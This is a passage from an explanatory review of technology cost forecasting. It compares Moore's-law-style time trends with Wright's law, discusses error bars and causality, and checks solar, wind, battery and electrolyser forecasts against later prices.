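A normal distribution makes very large shocks extremely rare, so if technologies advance by occasional breakthroughs, the error bars might be much too narrow. To check, Farmer and Lafond simulated random walks with heavy-tailed shocks, in which extreme years are more common than under a normal distribution. This raised the errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the excess in the real errors persisted at medium and long horizons. Carry-over between years reproduced that pattern better, and they concluded there was little evidence for heavy tails.

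Progress in electronic components looks jumpier in more recent data. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used 1.74 million product records from two distributors' catalogues to track the best available specifications, such as memory clock speed. They counted an advance when the best level improved by more than about 26% between one observed year and the next. Across 29 capabilities, 78% of these episodes lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year contributed an average of 79% of the total gain.

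Part of that concentration comes from how it was measured. Each window starts with a year selected for its large gain, so the next two years will usually show smaller gains. The study also records the best level reached so far, which can only rise or stay flat, while an industry's average cost can rise or fall. The results don't contradict the cost hindcasts, but they are a reason not to assume that performance records have the same smooth noise. They also fit poorly with a θ of 0.63, under which a big advance would tend to be followed by another better-than-average year.

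Jumps matter more for forecasts one or two years ahead than for longer ones, because the sum of many independent shocks is close to normally distributed even when the individual shocks are not.

#### Longer windows

Five-year windows are good for testing, but a forecaster would want the most accurate window. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of up to 16 years, and the errors fell as the window lengthened, by about as much as the formula predicts. For the median technology, lengthening the window from 5 to 16 years of changes reduces the predicted ten-year error from a factor of 1.65 to a factor of 1.46.

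This is some of the best evidence in the paper that the trends were steady. If drifts changed often, adding older data would eventually make the forecasts worse, but Farmer and Lafond found no window length at which this happened. However, each longer window excludes more technologies. Fewer than a third had enough data for windows above 16 years, and only five had enough for 35 years, though the pattern was still the same. Technologies with long, continuous cost records may also have had unusually stable trends.

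#### Progress that falls short

At long horizons, costs tended to end up higher than forecast (a positive error). This bias was not statistically significant up to eleven years ahead, even at the lenient 10% level, but there was evidence of a real bias beyond that.

A gradual slowdown in many technologies would produce a shortfall, but so few technologies contribute to the longest horizons that a slowdown in two or three of them could produce the same result. The model has no term for a slowdown, and its error bars extend equally far above and below the forecast on a logarithmic scale. In a fifteen- or twenty-year forecast, high costs are probably somewhat more likely than the formula implies.

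### Is the model right, or only useful?

Farmer and Lafond asked five questions about their model. They answered yes to four, which concerned the growth of the errors, the existence of a workable θ, the shape of the distribution and the effect of the window. They could not answer whether the model is well specified, meaning that technology costs really do evolve this way.

They thought a common θ was probably wrong. Drift and volatility vary enormously between technologies, so it would be odd if θ did not. The estimates for individual series differ widely, from 0.05 for solar modules and 0.19 for transistors to 0.75 for Danish wind turbines, but with so few years of data much of that spread could be noise. They still used a single value because an estimate of θ from five yearly changes is so unreliable that a fixed value, even a somewhat wrong one, gives better error bars.

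The two methods should give about the same θ if the model is exactly right and the series are long enough, so the gap between 0.25 and 0.63 is the clearest sign that at least one of these conditions fails. The gap could come from small-sample problems in estimating θ, from trends that change slope, or from shocks that take more than a year to have their full effect, and the data can't separate these explanations. Not knowing the cause matters little for a technology that resembles the 53, since the correction came from their actual errors, but if a technology's extra error has a different cause, the same θ might be too small.

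### Faster technologies are less steady

Technologies that improve faster also have larger yearly fluctuations. Across the 53, Farmer and Lafond fitted the line

K = 0.02 + 0.76|µ|

with an R² of 0.87, meaning that differences in speed account for 87% of the variation in volatility. A fit on logarithmic scales gives K proportional to |µ| to the power 0.72, with an R² of 0.73. By that version, a technology that improves twice as fast has a volatility about 1.6 times as large.

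The table compares four technologies. The last two columns are calculated from the formula with θ = 0.63 and the same window of 12 yearly changes for each technology, the longest window the DNA sequencing data allow.

| Technology | Drift µ | Volatility K | Forecast fall in cost over ten years | One-standard-deviation error after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 0.02 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.1 |
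| Solar modules | −0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 0.24 | about 150 | 3.9 |
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 0.83 | about 4,400 | about 110 |

A transistor forecast that is off by a factor of 3.9 is still mostly right, because the predicted change is much larger than the error. Solar modules improved more slowly, and their error was smaller but nearly as large as the predicted change. For DNA sequencing, the range of plausible outcomes spans four orders of magnitude.

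The straight-line fit is less impressive than its R² suggests. Only five of the 53 technologies improved quickly: transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing, with drifts between −0.36 and −0.84. The other 48 all had drifts of −0.12 or slower. Five points so far from the rest can determine the slope of a line almost by themselves. The line also predicts individual technologies poorly. It gives solar modules a volatility of 0.10 when the real figure is 0.15, and transistors 0.40 instead of 0.24.

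Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect the relation in advance. They suggested that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations. Some of the measured volatility may also be a change of trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) notes that sequencing costs suddenly began to fall much faster than Moore's law in January 2008, when its centres switched to second-generation machines. A model with one constant drift, fitted to 13 yearly figures, can only treat such a break as noise. The resulting K of 0.83 indicates that large surprises are possible, but the model treats them as random yearly shocks, even though the biggest came from a one-time change of method.

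### The solar forecast, worked through

Farmer and Lafond applied the formula to the price of solar modules, which stood at $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Thirty-three yearly changes gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For a forecast ten years ahead:

τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/33 = 13.0

A* = −1.26 + 2.62 × 13.0 = 32.9

variance = 0.15² × 32.9/1.40 = 0.53

standard deviation = √0.53 = 0.73

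Since e^0.73 is about 2.1, an error of one standard deviation means a price roughly twice or half the forecast. The same calculation for 2030, 17 years ahead, gives a standard deviation of 1.03, or a factor of 2.8. In 2013 dollars per watt, the forecasts are:

| Year | Median forecast | About two-thirds of outcomes | About 95% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15–$0.62 | $0.07–$1.29 |
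| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05–$0.42 | $0.02–$1.18 |

These ranges are wide for a technology with more than 30 years of data, and they can now be partly checked against prices since 2013. Farmer and Lafond attribute much of the width to a large departure from the trend in the early 2000s, which raised the estimate of K. Someone budgeting for modules would need to use the average of the possible 2030 prices, about $0.26, which is well above the median of $0.15 because the distribution has a long upper tail.

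The forecast also implies about a 5% chance that the price will be no lower in 2030 than in 2013. That would require a log error of at least 1.7, the entire expected decline, which is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution.

This probability depends heavily on θ, the only number in the forecast that comes from other technologies. It would be 1.3% with no carry-over and 1.6% with the θ of 0.05 estimated from solar data alone. Farmer and Lafond's figure is 5% because forecasts for other technologies missed by more than their yearly fluctuations would suggest. A forecaster who looked only at the solar data would have put the probability about three times too low, and so been too confident that the price would fall.

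They also used the formula to estimate when solar modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical competitor that costs a third as much as solar in 2013 and whose cost stays flat on average. At its usual rate, solar's cost takes 11 years to fall by a factor of three, so the median forecasts cross in 2024 however volatile the competitor's cost is. That volatility does affect the odds at other dates. Solar has about a 72% chance of being cheaper in 2030 if the competitor's cost never moves, but a 66% chance if it is as volatile as solar's. The 66% figure assumes that shocks to the two technologies are independent. A jump in the price of steel could raise both costs without changing which is cheaper, and shared shocks like that would make solar more likely to be cheaper in 2030.

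## Whether counting production improves on counting years

The random-walk forecasts use only a technology's past costs. Wright's law also uses cumulative production, so it should forecast better if production carries extra information about future costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* tested this by repeating Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts with Wright's law in place of the time trend. It kept 51 of their 53 technologies, dropping DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown.

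### Wright's law in yearly changes

The paper relates each year's change in cost to that year's growth in experience, its term for cumulative production:

change in log cost = ω × (change in log experience) + shock

The exponent ω is negative when costs fall as production accumulates (it equals −w in the earlier formula). Solar modules have an ω of −0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts their cost by about 23%. As in the random walk, each forecast starts from the latest cost, and the shocks, which have standard deviation σ, affect costs permanently.

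To forecast τ years ahead, the tester estimates ω from the last five yearly changes and multiplies it by the growth in experience up to the target year. New shocks add σ²τ to the variance of the log error. Any mistake in ω also adds to the error, and the more experience grows, the more that mistake matters. Writing X for the yearly change in log experience, the full formula is

variance of the log error = σ² × [τ + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

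Suppose X is 0.20 every year, past and future. For a ten-year forecast from five past changes, the second term is (10 × 0.20)² / (5 × 0.20²) = 20. The matching term in the random-walk formula, τ²/m, is also 20. Any other constant growth rate gives the same result, so Wright's law has no advantage over the random walk when production grows steadily.

If the five past values of X were instead 0, 0.40, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, the average would still be 0.20, but the sum of squares would rise from 0.20 to 0.34 and the second term would drop to 11.8. Uneven growth helps because the forecaster can see how cost responds to fast and slow years. The typical ten-year error would shrink by about 15%, provided that costs follow Wright's law.

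Few of the 51 technologies had such an uneven history. For more than 40 of them, the standard deviation of X was less than a third of its average, which would reduce the second term by less than 10%.

### Why the two laws usually agree

Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law follows automatically if cost and cumulative production both change exponentially. If log cost changes by µ a year and log experience grows by r a year, then

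ω = µ/r

A product that costs $100, with µ = −0.10 and r = 0.25, has an ω of −0.40. Over ten years, the time trend predicts a change in log cost of 10 × −0.10 = −1.0. Wright's law predicts the same change, −0.40 × (10 × 0.25) = −1.0, so both forecast a cost of about $37.

The paper estimated ω separately from µ and r, so we can check how well the identity holds:

| Technology | µ | r | µ/r | Estimated ω |
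|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Ethylene | −0.060 | 0.114 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.07 |

Wind turbines fit worst because their production growth varied widely from year to year. If their cumulative production keeps growing at its average rate, Wright's law predicts that the cost in ten years will be 78% of today's, and the time trend predicts 68%.

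The identity holds for any two exponential trends, whether or not one causes the other. Milk has an ω of −2.6, which would mean that each doubling of experience cuts its cost by 83%. The figure is so large because cumulative milk production grows by only 0.7% a year, not because dairy farmers learn unusually fast. At that rate, a doubling takes about a century, which is long enough for small annual cost reductions to add up to a large one.

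Exponential growth in experience is common because a running total smooths out the ups and downs of annual output. Suppose an industry has made 1,000 units and usually makes 100 a year. If output halves to 50, the total grows by 5% that year instead of 10%, so a severe slump in production makes only a small dent in the growth of experience. The paper derives an approximate rule for this:

variance of X ≈ (volatility of production)² × tanh(g/2)

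Here g is the average growth rate of production, and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) term is close to g/2 when growth is slow. With g = 0.10 and a production volatility of 0.20, the standard deviation of X is about 0.045. Real data show similar smoothing. Primary aluminium output had a volatility of 0.256, compared with only 0.040 for its cumulative total.

Some of this smoothness comes from how the researchers estimated production before the records began. Most records start long after a product's first sale, so the researchers assumed that production had always grown at its average recorded rate. For milk, this adds about 125 years' worth of output to the starting total. The aggregate results changed little when they built the experience series in slightly different ways, but a large starting total makes experience look more like a steady time trend.

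### A small gain from information that forecasters lack

In the hindcasts, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than the time trend. Its advantage was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. When one method's forecast was too high, the other's was usually too high by a similar amount.

Even this small lead in the hindcasts relied on the true future production figures, and an error in forecasting production could easily cancel it. The paper's solar forecast assumes that cumulative production will keep growing by about 37% a year, in which case the two laws give almost identical forecasts. If the log of cumulative production instead grew half as fast and Wright's law were exactly right, the ten-year forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.8.

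The error bars were reasonably good. The paper allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year, as Farmer and Lafond had done, and set this carryover at 0.19, the average of the estimates for individual technologies. The real errors were compatible with simulations based on that value. A value of about 0.4 matched the errors best, but the best-fitting value varied with the estimation window and the maximum horizon, which suggests that the model is not quite right.

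#### Why an earlier study disagreed

Alberth (2008), in *Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve*, found forecasts based on cumulative capacity "vastly superior" to forecasts based on time. The disagreement probably comes from which technologies were chosen and how they were tested. Alberth described both in an earlier working paper, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (2007).

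Alberth used 12 technologies that were still in their growth stages, nearly all with enough data to forecast at least three doublings of output. For laser diodes, the data allowed forecasts over 13 doublings in 12 years. A young industry's cumulative output cannot keep growing at its initial rate. If a factory makes 100 units every year, its cumulative output grows by 100% in the second year, 50% in the third and 33% in the fourth. So if costs follow Wright's law, a time trend fitted to the early years will predict costs that are much too low. Most of the 51 technologies in the later study grew much more steadily, and many were industrial chemicals.

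The comparison also depends on the fitting method. Alberth fitted each experience curve to the levels of all the data available so far, starting with two points. A time trend fitted that way would still give weight to the fast early years after progress had slowed. The later study re-estimated its time trend from the last five yearly changes and started from the latest cost, which made the time trend perform better against the experience curve.

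Alberth also made forecasts for a given number of doublings rather than years. One doubling typically took two to six years. These forecasts suit someone who wants to know what a technology will cost after a certain amount of production, but they don't predict when that production will happen.

The choice of technologies is probably the most important of these differences. Wright's law should have the largest advantage when production growth changes a lot, and Alberth's sample had many such cases. But a result from 12 successful technologies may depend heavily on two or three of them.

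### Does production cause the fall in cost?

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, Nordhaus (2014) warned about using experience curves in energy and climate models. Low prices increase demand, and costs also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as advances in other industries.

Nordhaus's model includes both effects. Outside progress lowers log cost by a each year, and the true learning exponent is b. Demand grows by d a year on its own, and by a further ε percent for each 1% fall in price. If everything grows exponentially, the measured exponent is

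ω = −(a + bd)/(aε + d)

Suppose that production has no effect on cost, so b = 0. Outside progress lowers log cost by 0.03 a year, log demand would grow by 0.05 a year at constant prices, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. Log production then grows by 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 a year, and the measured exponent is −0.03/0.08 = −0.375. That corresponds to a 23% fall in cost per doubling of production, the same as the estimate for solar modules, even though production caused none of the fall in this example.

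If demand grows only when prices fall, d is zero and the formula reduces to −1/ε. The experience curve would then measure only how buyers respond to price, whatever the true value of b.

Adding time to the regression rarely solves the problem, for the same reason that Nordhaus's two-variable formula forecast so badly. In his data, adding time changed some exponents by more than a factor of ten.

#### American production in the Second World War

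Researchers can separate the two effects only if production changes for reasons unrelated to price. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, found a good example in American military production during the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what they needed to fight, and a War Department review board said in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Output rose rapidly, levelled off and then fell, so experience did not grow steadily with time.

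Production of Ford's M-20 armoured car began in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle fell more or less continuously throughout, which fits a rule based on cumulative production better than one based on current output.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost came with experience and how much with time:

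| Data | Series used | Average monthly fall in log cost | Cost reduction per doubling of experience, allowing for time | Share of the fall due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per aircraft, ship or vehicle | 152 | 0.066 | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs of military products | 523 | 0.008 | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices by military branch | 7 | 0.008 | 7% | 46% |

They concluded that experience and outside progress contributed roughly equally, and that current monthly output had little additional effect. In the labour data, a standard regression without a time trend gave a 20% cost reduction per doubling, the same figure Wright reported in 1936. Estimating from monthly changes and allowing for time lowered the estimate to 14%.

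The labour data give the strongest evidence for an effect of experience, but they leave out the cost of machinery, which factories were adding rapidly. The evidence is weakest in the contract prices, where the effect was not statistically significant at the 5% level with time included and disappeared when each branch had its own time trend. The results also depend on estimates of how much each industry had produced before the war. Lafond and colleagues found that outside progress could not account for more than about 70% of the fall without implausible changes to those estimates.

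Lafond and colleagues have good evidence that large orders lowered costs, but the equal split is only a rough estimate. Their measure of experience also captures anything else that grew along with a product's output, including research on that product. Wartime factories mostly mass-produced fixed designs, whereas solar panels and computer chips go through many generations.

#### Progress without sales

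In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) studied 13 technologies that became cheaper or better before anyone produced them commercially. Deliberate research and development produced the improvements by creating new materials, changing production processes and making features smaller. Funk wrote in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements.

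Funk and Magee's cases show that technologies can improve without commercial production. They don't show how often this happens, because Funk and Magee chose technologies where it had. Wright's law cannot explain the earliest progress, since there is no cumulative commercial output to count. Forecasters can still use a time trend if someone has recorded the technology's performance.

Christopher Magee and other colleagues also looked for exponential progress, and a 2014 version of their study covered 73 performance measures in 28 fields, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016). Performance improved roughly exponentially, but at very different rates. In the 2016 version, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where annual patent output did not grow exponentially.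 If progress depended on accumulated effort as Wright's law describes, slower growth in effort should have slowed the fall in cost.

That is evidence against a simple experience curve, but patents are a poor substitute for production figures. A company can double its output without filing a patent, or file many patents for a product it never sells.

### When the cause matters

Take again the $100 product whose log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year while log experience has grown by 0.20. Three explanations fit that past equally well, but their ten-year forecasts differ if production growth changes:

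| What caused the past fall | Experience keeps growing by 0.20 | Subsidies raise growth to 0.30 | Growth slows to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | $37 | $37 | $37 |
| Time and experience equally | $37 | $29 | $47 |
| Experience alone | $37 | $22 | $61 |

If production keeps growing as before, the forecast is the same whatever caused the past fall in price, but how much a subsidy would lower the price depends on the cause. If experience caused half the fall, as the wartime study roughly suggests, the subsidy would lower the price from $37 to $29, a little over half the reduction Wright's law would predict.

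The cause can also matter when nobody intervenes. Production cannot grow by 37% a year forever, and a time trend cannot account for a slowdown as the market fills up. The hindcasts could not test this well because production of most of their technologies was still growing steadily.

Even if Wright's law is causal, it is unreliable for estimating the total cost of a subsidy, because a modest error in the slope greatly changes how much production the government has to support. Suppose a new technology costs twice as much as its competitor. Its cumulative production must grow about sixfold before the costs are equal if ω is −0.38, but sixteenfold if ω is −0.25.

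Alberth found errors of this kind in historical data. For Brazilian ethanol, the experience curve could not predict the total extra spending needed to match petrol prices, even to within a factor of ten, until about 70% of that money had been spent. For gas power plants, cost forecasts two doublings ahead were within about 18% of the actual values, but estimates of the total spending needed to reach the 1997 cost were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten or more.

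### Patents as another source of information

Researchers have also used patents to estimate how quickly whole fields of technology improve.

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, found that fields tend to improve faster when their patents are cited often and draw on recent knowledge. A measure combining these two features had a correlation of 0.76 with the improvement rate, which accounts for about 58% of the variation between the 28 fields.

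Giorgio Triulzi and Magee later developed a model based on the network of citations between US patents. According to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017), its two best predictors are how central a field's cited patents are in the whole network and how quickly the field's number of highly cited patents grows each year. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee published another study of patent-based estimates in 2020, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) was an attempt to extend the approach to every technology.

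These estimates are most useful for fields with patents but no good record of cost or performance. Where a record exists, a correlation across fields does not show that patents would improve on the trend line, because a forecaster can already see from past costs that transistor costs fall faster than milk costs. Researchers would have to run hindcasts with and without the patent data to test whether patents add accuracy. Among technologies with a cost record, patents might help most where the record covers only a few years, since the estimated drift is then unreliable and an independent estimate could correct it.

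## Energy cost forecasts checked against later prices

In a hindcast, the formula is fitted without the later data, but the researcher already knows which technologies succeeded and may choose the data or the method accordingly. Publishing a forecast in advance removes much of that freedom. Most of the published trend forecasts that can now be checked concern energy, especially solar power. They have generally been closer to the outcome than expert surveys, and much closer than the large models used in climate policy. In the 2010s they mostly predicted too little progress, but electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, have since progressed less than almost everyone expected.

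### Solar electricity in 2020

Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. The range shows the expected size of the error in each direction, not a 95% interval, so the actual cost should fall within such a range only about half the time. The paper was published in February 2013, but its data end in 2009, so four of the eleven years covered by the forecast had already passed.

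Whether the forecast succeeded depends on whether we count large solar plants or household rooftops. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants worldwide at 5.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020. Nagy and colleagues wrote that electricity from large plants typically costs two-thirds as much as electricity from rooftops, so we can use IRENA's figure to estimate one for households. The investment bank Lazard estimated 15 to 23 cents for American rooftops in the same year. The table converts these figures to 2009 dollars with the US consumer price index, because we assume the forecast uses 2009 prices.

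| Measure of household solar cost in 2020 | 2020 dollars | 2009 dollars | Compared with the forecast of 6 cents (3–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World average for large plants, scaled up to households | 8.6 cents | 7.1 cents | Inside the range, 18% too high |
| American rooftops | 15–23 cents | 12–19 cents | Above the range |

American rooftop systems have large sales, permit and labour costs, which have fallen more slowly than panel prices. A forecast that was nearly right for the world's solar industry would therefore have been wrong by a factor of two or three for a typical American house.

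The same paper forecasts a price of 2 cents for 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The upper limit is barely lower than the one for 2020, so the forecast's error would be fairly ordinary even after a decade of almost no progress.

An earlier forecast is a cleaner test because it was public before any of the decade's prices were known. In a 2010 article in *Nature*, Farmer and three co-authors used Wright's law to forecast solar costs in 2020. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that this forecast was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the International Energy Agency (IEA) or with the main climate-policy models. Farmer is an author of both papers, and the later one mentions the comparison only in passing and doesn't give the size of the error.

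### Solar modules in 2024

Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of the modules alone, which avoids installation costs. They started from $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their drift, volatility and error formula give a median forecast for 2024 of $0.27 in 2013 dollars. About two-thirds of outcomes should fall between $0.13 and $0.59, and about 95% between $0.06 and $1.24.

By 2024, solar modules no longer had a single world price. Chinese modules sold wholesale for about $0.10 per watt, while tariffs kept American prices at roughly $0.25 to $0.30. US consumer prices had risen by about 35% since 2013, so these prices are about $0.07 and $0.19 to $0.22 in the 2013 dollars the forecast used.

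The American price is slightly below the median and well inside the two-thirds range. The Chinese price is about a quarter of the median. That is 1.7 standard deviations below it, which is still inside the 95% range. Under the formula, the chance of a price that low or lower was about 5%.

Some of that gap may not last. Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed, and many were selling at a loss. The random walk carries a price fall forward permanently, whether it was caused by a glut or by a better production process. If prices recover when factories close, a new forecast started from the 2024 price will be too low.

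### Trend lines against experts

Farmer and Lafond noticed that their formula gave much wider ranges for future solar module costs than individual experts gave for solar electricity costs. They also mentioned a 2008 survey that asked experts how likely modules were to cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030, and judged the answers broadly comparable with their forecast. Their formula puts the probability at about 75%. Both Chinese and American module prices had fallen below $0.30 per watt by 2024.

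*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) systematically compared expert elicitations with four statistical methods, scoring all of them against costs in 2019. An expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give a best guess and a range for a future cost. Some of the statistical methods were based on time, as in Moore's law, and others on deployment, as in Wright's law. *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, lists the six technologies as nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, alkaline electrolysers and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers.

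The statistical methods' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, although some of the four methods did better than others. Each range ran from the forecast's 5th to its 95th percentile, so it should contain the outcome 90% of the time. The statistical medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC that includes comments from the researchers.

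The range test favours methods that give wide ranges, and a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome but be useless for planning. Meng and colleagues also produced forecasts for 2030, in which the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the statistical ones. The result for the medians matters more, because a method cannot improve its median by widening its range.

The study also tested the experts more strictly than the trend lines. Researchers collected the experts' forecasts between 2007 and 2016, before anyone knew the 2019 costs. The statistical forecasts were hindcasts, made after those costs were known, and their formulas had become prominent partly because they described solar power and similar technologies well.

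#### Too pessimistic in the same direction

Expert and trend-line forecasts both underestimated progress. The median forecasts were higher than the actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

Six technologies are too few to establish a general bias. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of the six would be too high about 11% of the time. That calculation also assumes the six are independent, but two are kinds of wind power and two are kinds of electrolyser. In the older hindcasts, the errors went in the opposite direction, as costs more than eleven years ahead tended to end up higher than Farmer and Lafond's method predicted. Laura Diaz Anadon, the study's senior author, made a similar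 point to CMCC, saying that the study covers one period and correlated technologies.

Still, if the explanation is right, the trends did change in the 2010s, and solar power became unexpectedly cheap. People are less likely to call this a failed forecast than they would be if prices had unexpectedly stopped falling, but either error can occur because a trend line doesn't account for future policy changes, such as a new subsidy programme.

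#### What experts may still be good for

In a 2015 survey, 163 wind power specialists expected costs to fall by 24% to 30% by 2030. Costs then fell much faster. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that when the survey was repeated in 2020, the expected future costs were half those in the first survey. The newer forecast is a decline of 37% to 49% by 2050, or only about 2% a year. That is again far slower than the recent decline, so the expert forecast and an extrapolation of the trend will differ clearly over the coming decade.

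A new technology may not have a cost trend to extrapolate. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a way to use experts in such cases without asking them for a cost. In 2024 work by Sievert and colleagues, experts rated how complex a technology's parts were and how much each project had to be customised. The researchers then matched those ratings to the experience curves of existing technologies with similar traits. When they checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. This is also a hindcast, because the researchers knew how those three technologies had turned out, but experts can probably rate these traits better than they can predict a technology's cost in 2030.

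### Trend lines against energy-system models

Governments mostly get their long-range energy cost forecasts from integrated assessment models rather than surveys or simple trend lines. These models simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together, and supply scenarios to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of installing solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected declines averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, while the actual cost fell by 15% a year.

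Over ten years, those percentages produce very different prices. The third row of the table shows a simple extrapolation in which prices fall 10% a year, roughly the rate at which module prices had been falling since 1980.

| Yearly fall | Cost in 2020 of a system that cost $100 in 2010 | Ratio to the actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 | 3.9 |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 | 2.7 |
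| 10% (long-run module trend) | $35 | 1.8 |
| 15% (actual) | $20 | 1.0 |

The trend line was wrong by nearly a factor of two, an ordinary ten-year error for a technology as volatile as solar. The average model projection was wrong by a factor of four. Although the model projections start in 2010, some were made several years later, when much of the fall in cost had already happened, which gave the modellers an advantage over the extrapolation in the table.

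Many of these models include Wright's law, but modellers usually add limits, such as a maximum speed of deployment or a minimum cost. They do this because the models calculate the cheapest energy system, often assuming that future costs are known perfectly. Since solar gets cheaper the more of it we build, a model without limits would add it faster than factories or electricity grids could manage.

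Limits on deployment can by themselves make a model's cost forecasts very pessimistic, even when its experience curve is reasonable. Solar module costs fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. At that learning rate, costs fall by about 13% a year if cumulative production grows by 44% a year, the rate at which solar energy use has grown over the last 30 years. If a limit on deployment holds growth to 7%, costs fall by only about 2.5% a year, close to the average projection. I don't know whether this happened in the nine teams' models.

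The comparison also mixes errors in projecting deployment with errors in projecting cost from deployment. Way and colleagues used actual deployment figures when they tested their own method on past data, whereas the integrated assessment models projected both deployment and cost. A fairer test would put the actual deployment figures into the models' experience curves and measure how much error remained.

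Modellers call these numbers "projections" rather than forecasts because they describe what would follow from a set of assumptions. Way and colleagues accept this but object to how people use them, since a policymaker who reads that solar will be expensive in 2030 will probably treat the number as a prediction. They found that even the most optimistic scenarios from the models and the IEA were higher than the observed costs. They also found that real solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the minimums that modellers had set between 1997 and 2020. Some minimum must exist, because glass, metal and land cost money, but nobody has shown what it is.

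The nine teams' 2,905 projections are much weaker evidence than 2,905 independent projections would be, because teams share data and assumptions and all the projections concern one technology in one decade. Way and colleagues say that the same models do better on mature technologies such as fossil fuels. But *Clean technology cost projections*, a more recent collection of cost data, still describes many projections for two fast-changing technologies, solar power and batteries, as too pessimistic.

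### Four forecasts from 2020

Way and colleagues then forecast the costs of solar power, wind power, batteries and PEM electrolysers up to 2050, using the yearly-change version of Wright's law with a carry-over of 0.19 for every technology. The observed data end in 2020. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) had released a working paper with the same title in September 2021, before most of the price rises that followed the pandemic.

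These forecasts give a range of costs for a stated amount of deployment. In the "Fast Transition" scenario, which replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, the 95% range for solar electricity in 2050 is $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour (0.2 to 4 cents per kilowatt-hour). The paper is best known for adding up such costs across the energy system and concluding that the fast transition has about an 80% chance of being cheaper than keeping fossil fuels, before counting climate benefits. It is too early to check that claim, but several years of component prices are available.

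The table uses IRENA's world average costs for electricity from new plants and lithium-ion battery pack prices from an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF. The last two columns are adjusted for inflation.

| Technology | 2020 | Latest figure | Latest, in 2020 dollars | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large solar plants (cents per kWh) | 5.7 | 4.3 (2024) | 3.5 | 11% |
| Onshore wind (cents per kWh) | 3.9 | 3.4 (2024) | 2.8 | 8% |
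| Battery packs ($ per kWh of storage) | 137 | 108 (2025) | 87 | 9% |

Way and colleagues put the earlier decline for all three at close to 10% a year. The later declines are near that rate, despite a pandemic, a war and a sharp rise in interest rates. But a few years is a short test, and even a mediocre method should do reasonably well over that period.

#### The battery price rise of 2022

Battery packs had become cheaper in every year of BloombergNEF's survey until 2022, when shortages of lithium and other materials pushed the average price up by 7% after inflation, to $151 per kilowatt-hour. Way and colleagues knew about the shortages by the time the journal published their paper. They wrote that solar costs had also risen for a while in the mid-2000s, and that their method allows for such fluctuations because it estimates volatility from past data.

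We can check roughly whether the rise was within the expected error. Lithium-ion batteries got 12% cheaper a year between 1995 and 2018. Two years at that rate would have taken the price from $137 in 2020 to $106 in 2022, in 2020 dollars. The actual 2022 price was about $134, or 26% higher. If batteries are as volatile as Farmer and Lafond's line suggests for a technology improving at that rate, one standard deviation at two years is a factor of about 1.23. The 2022 price was therefore slightly more than one standard deviation above the forecast, and errors of that size should happen fairly often.

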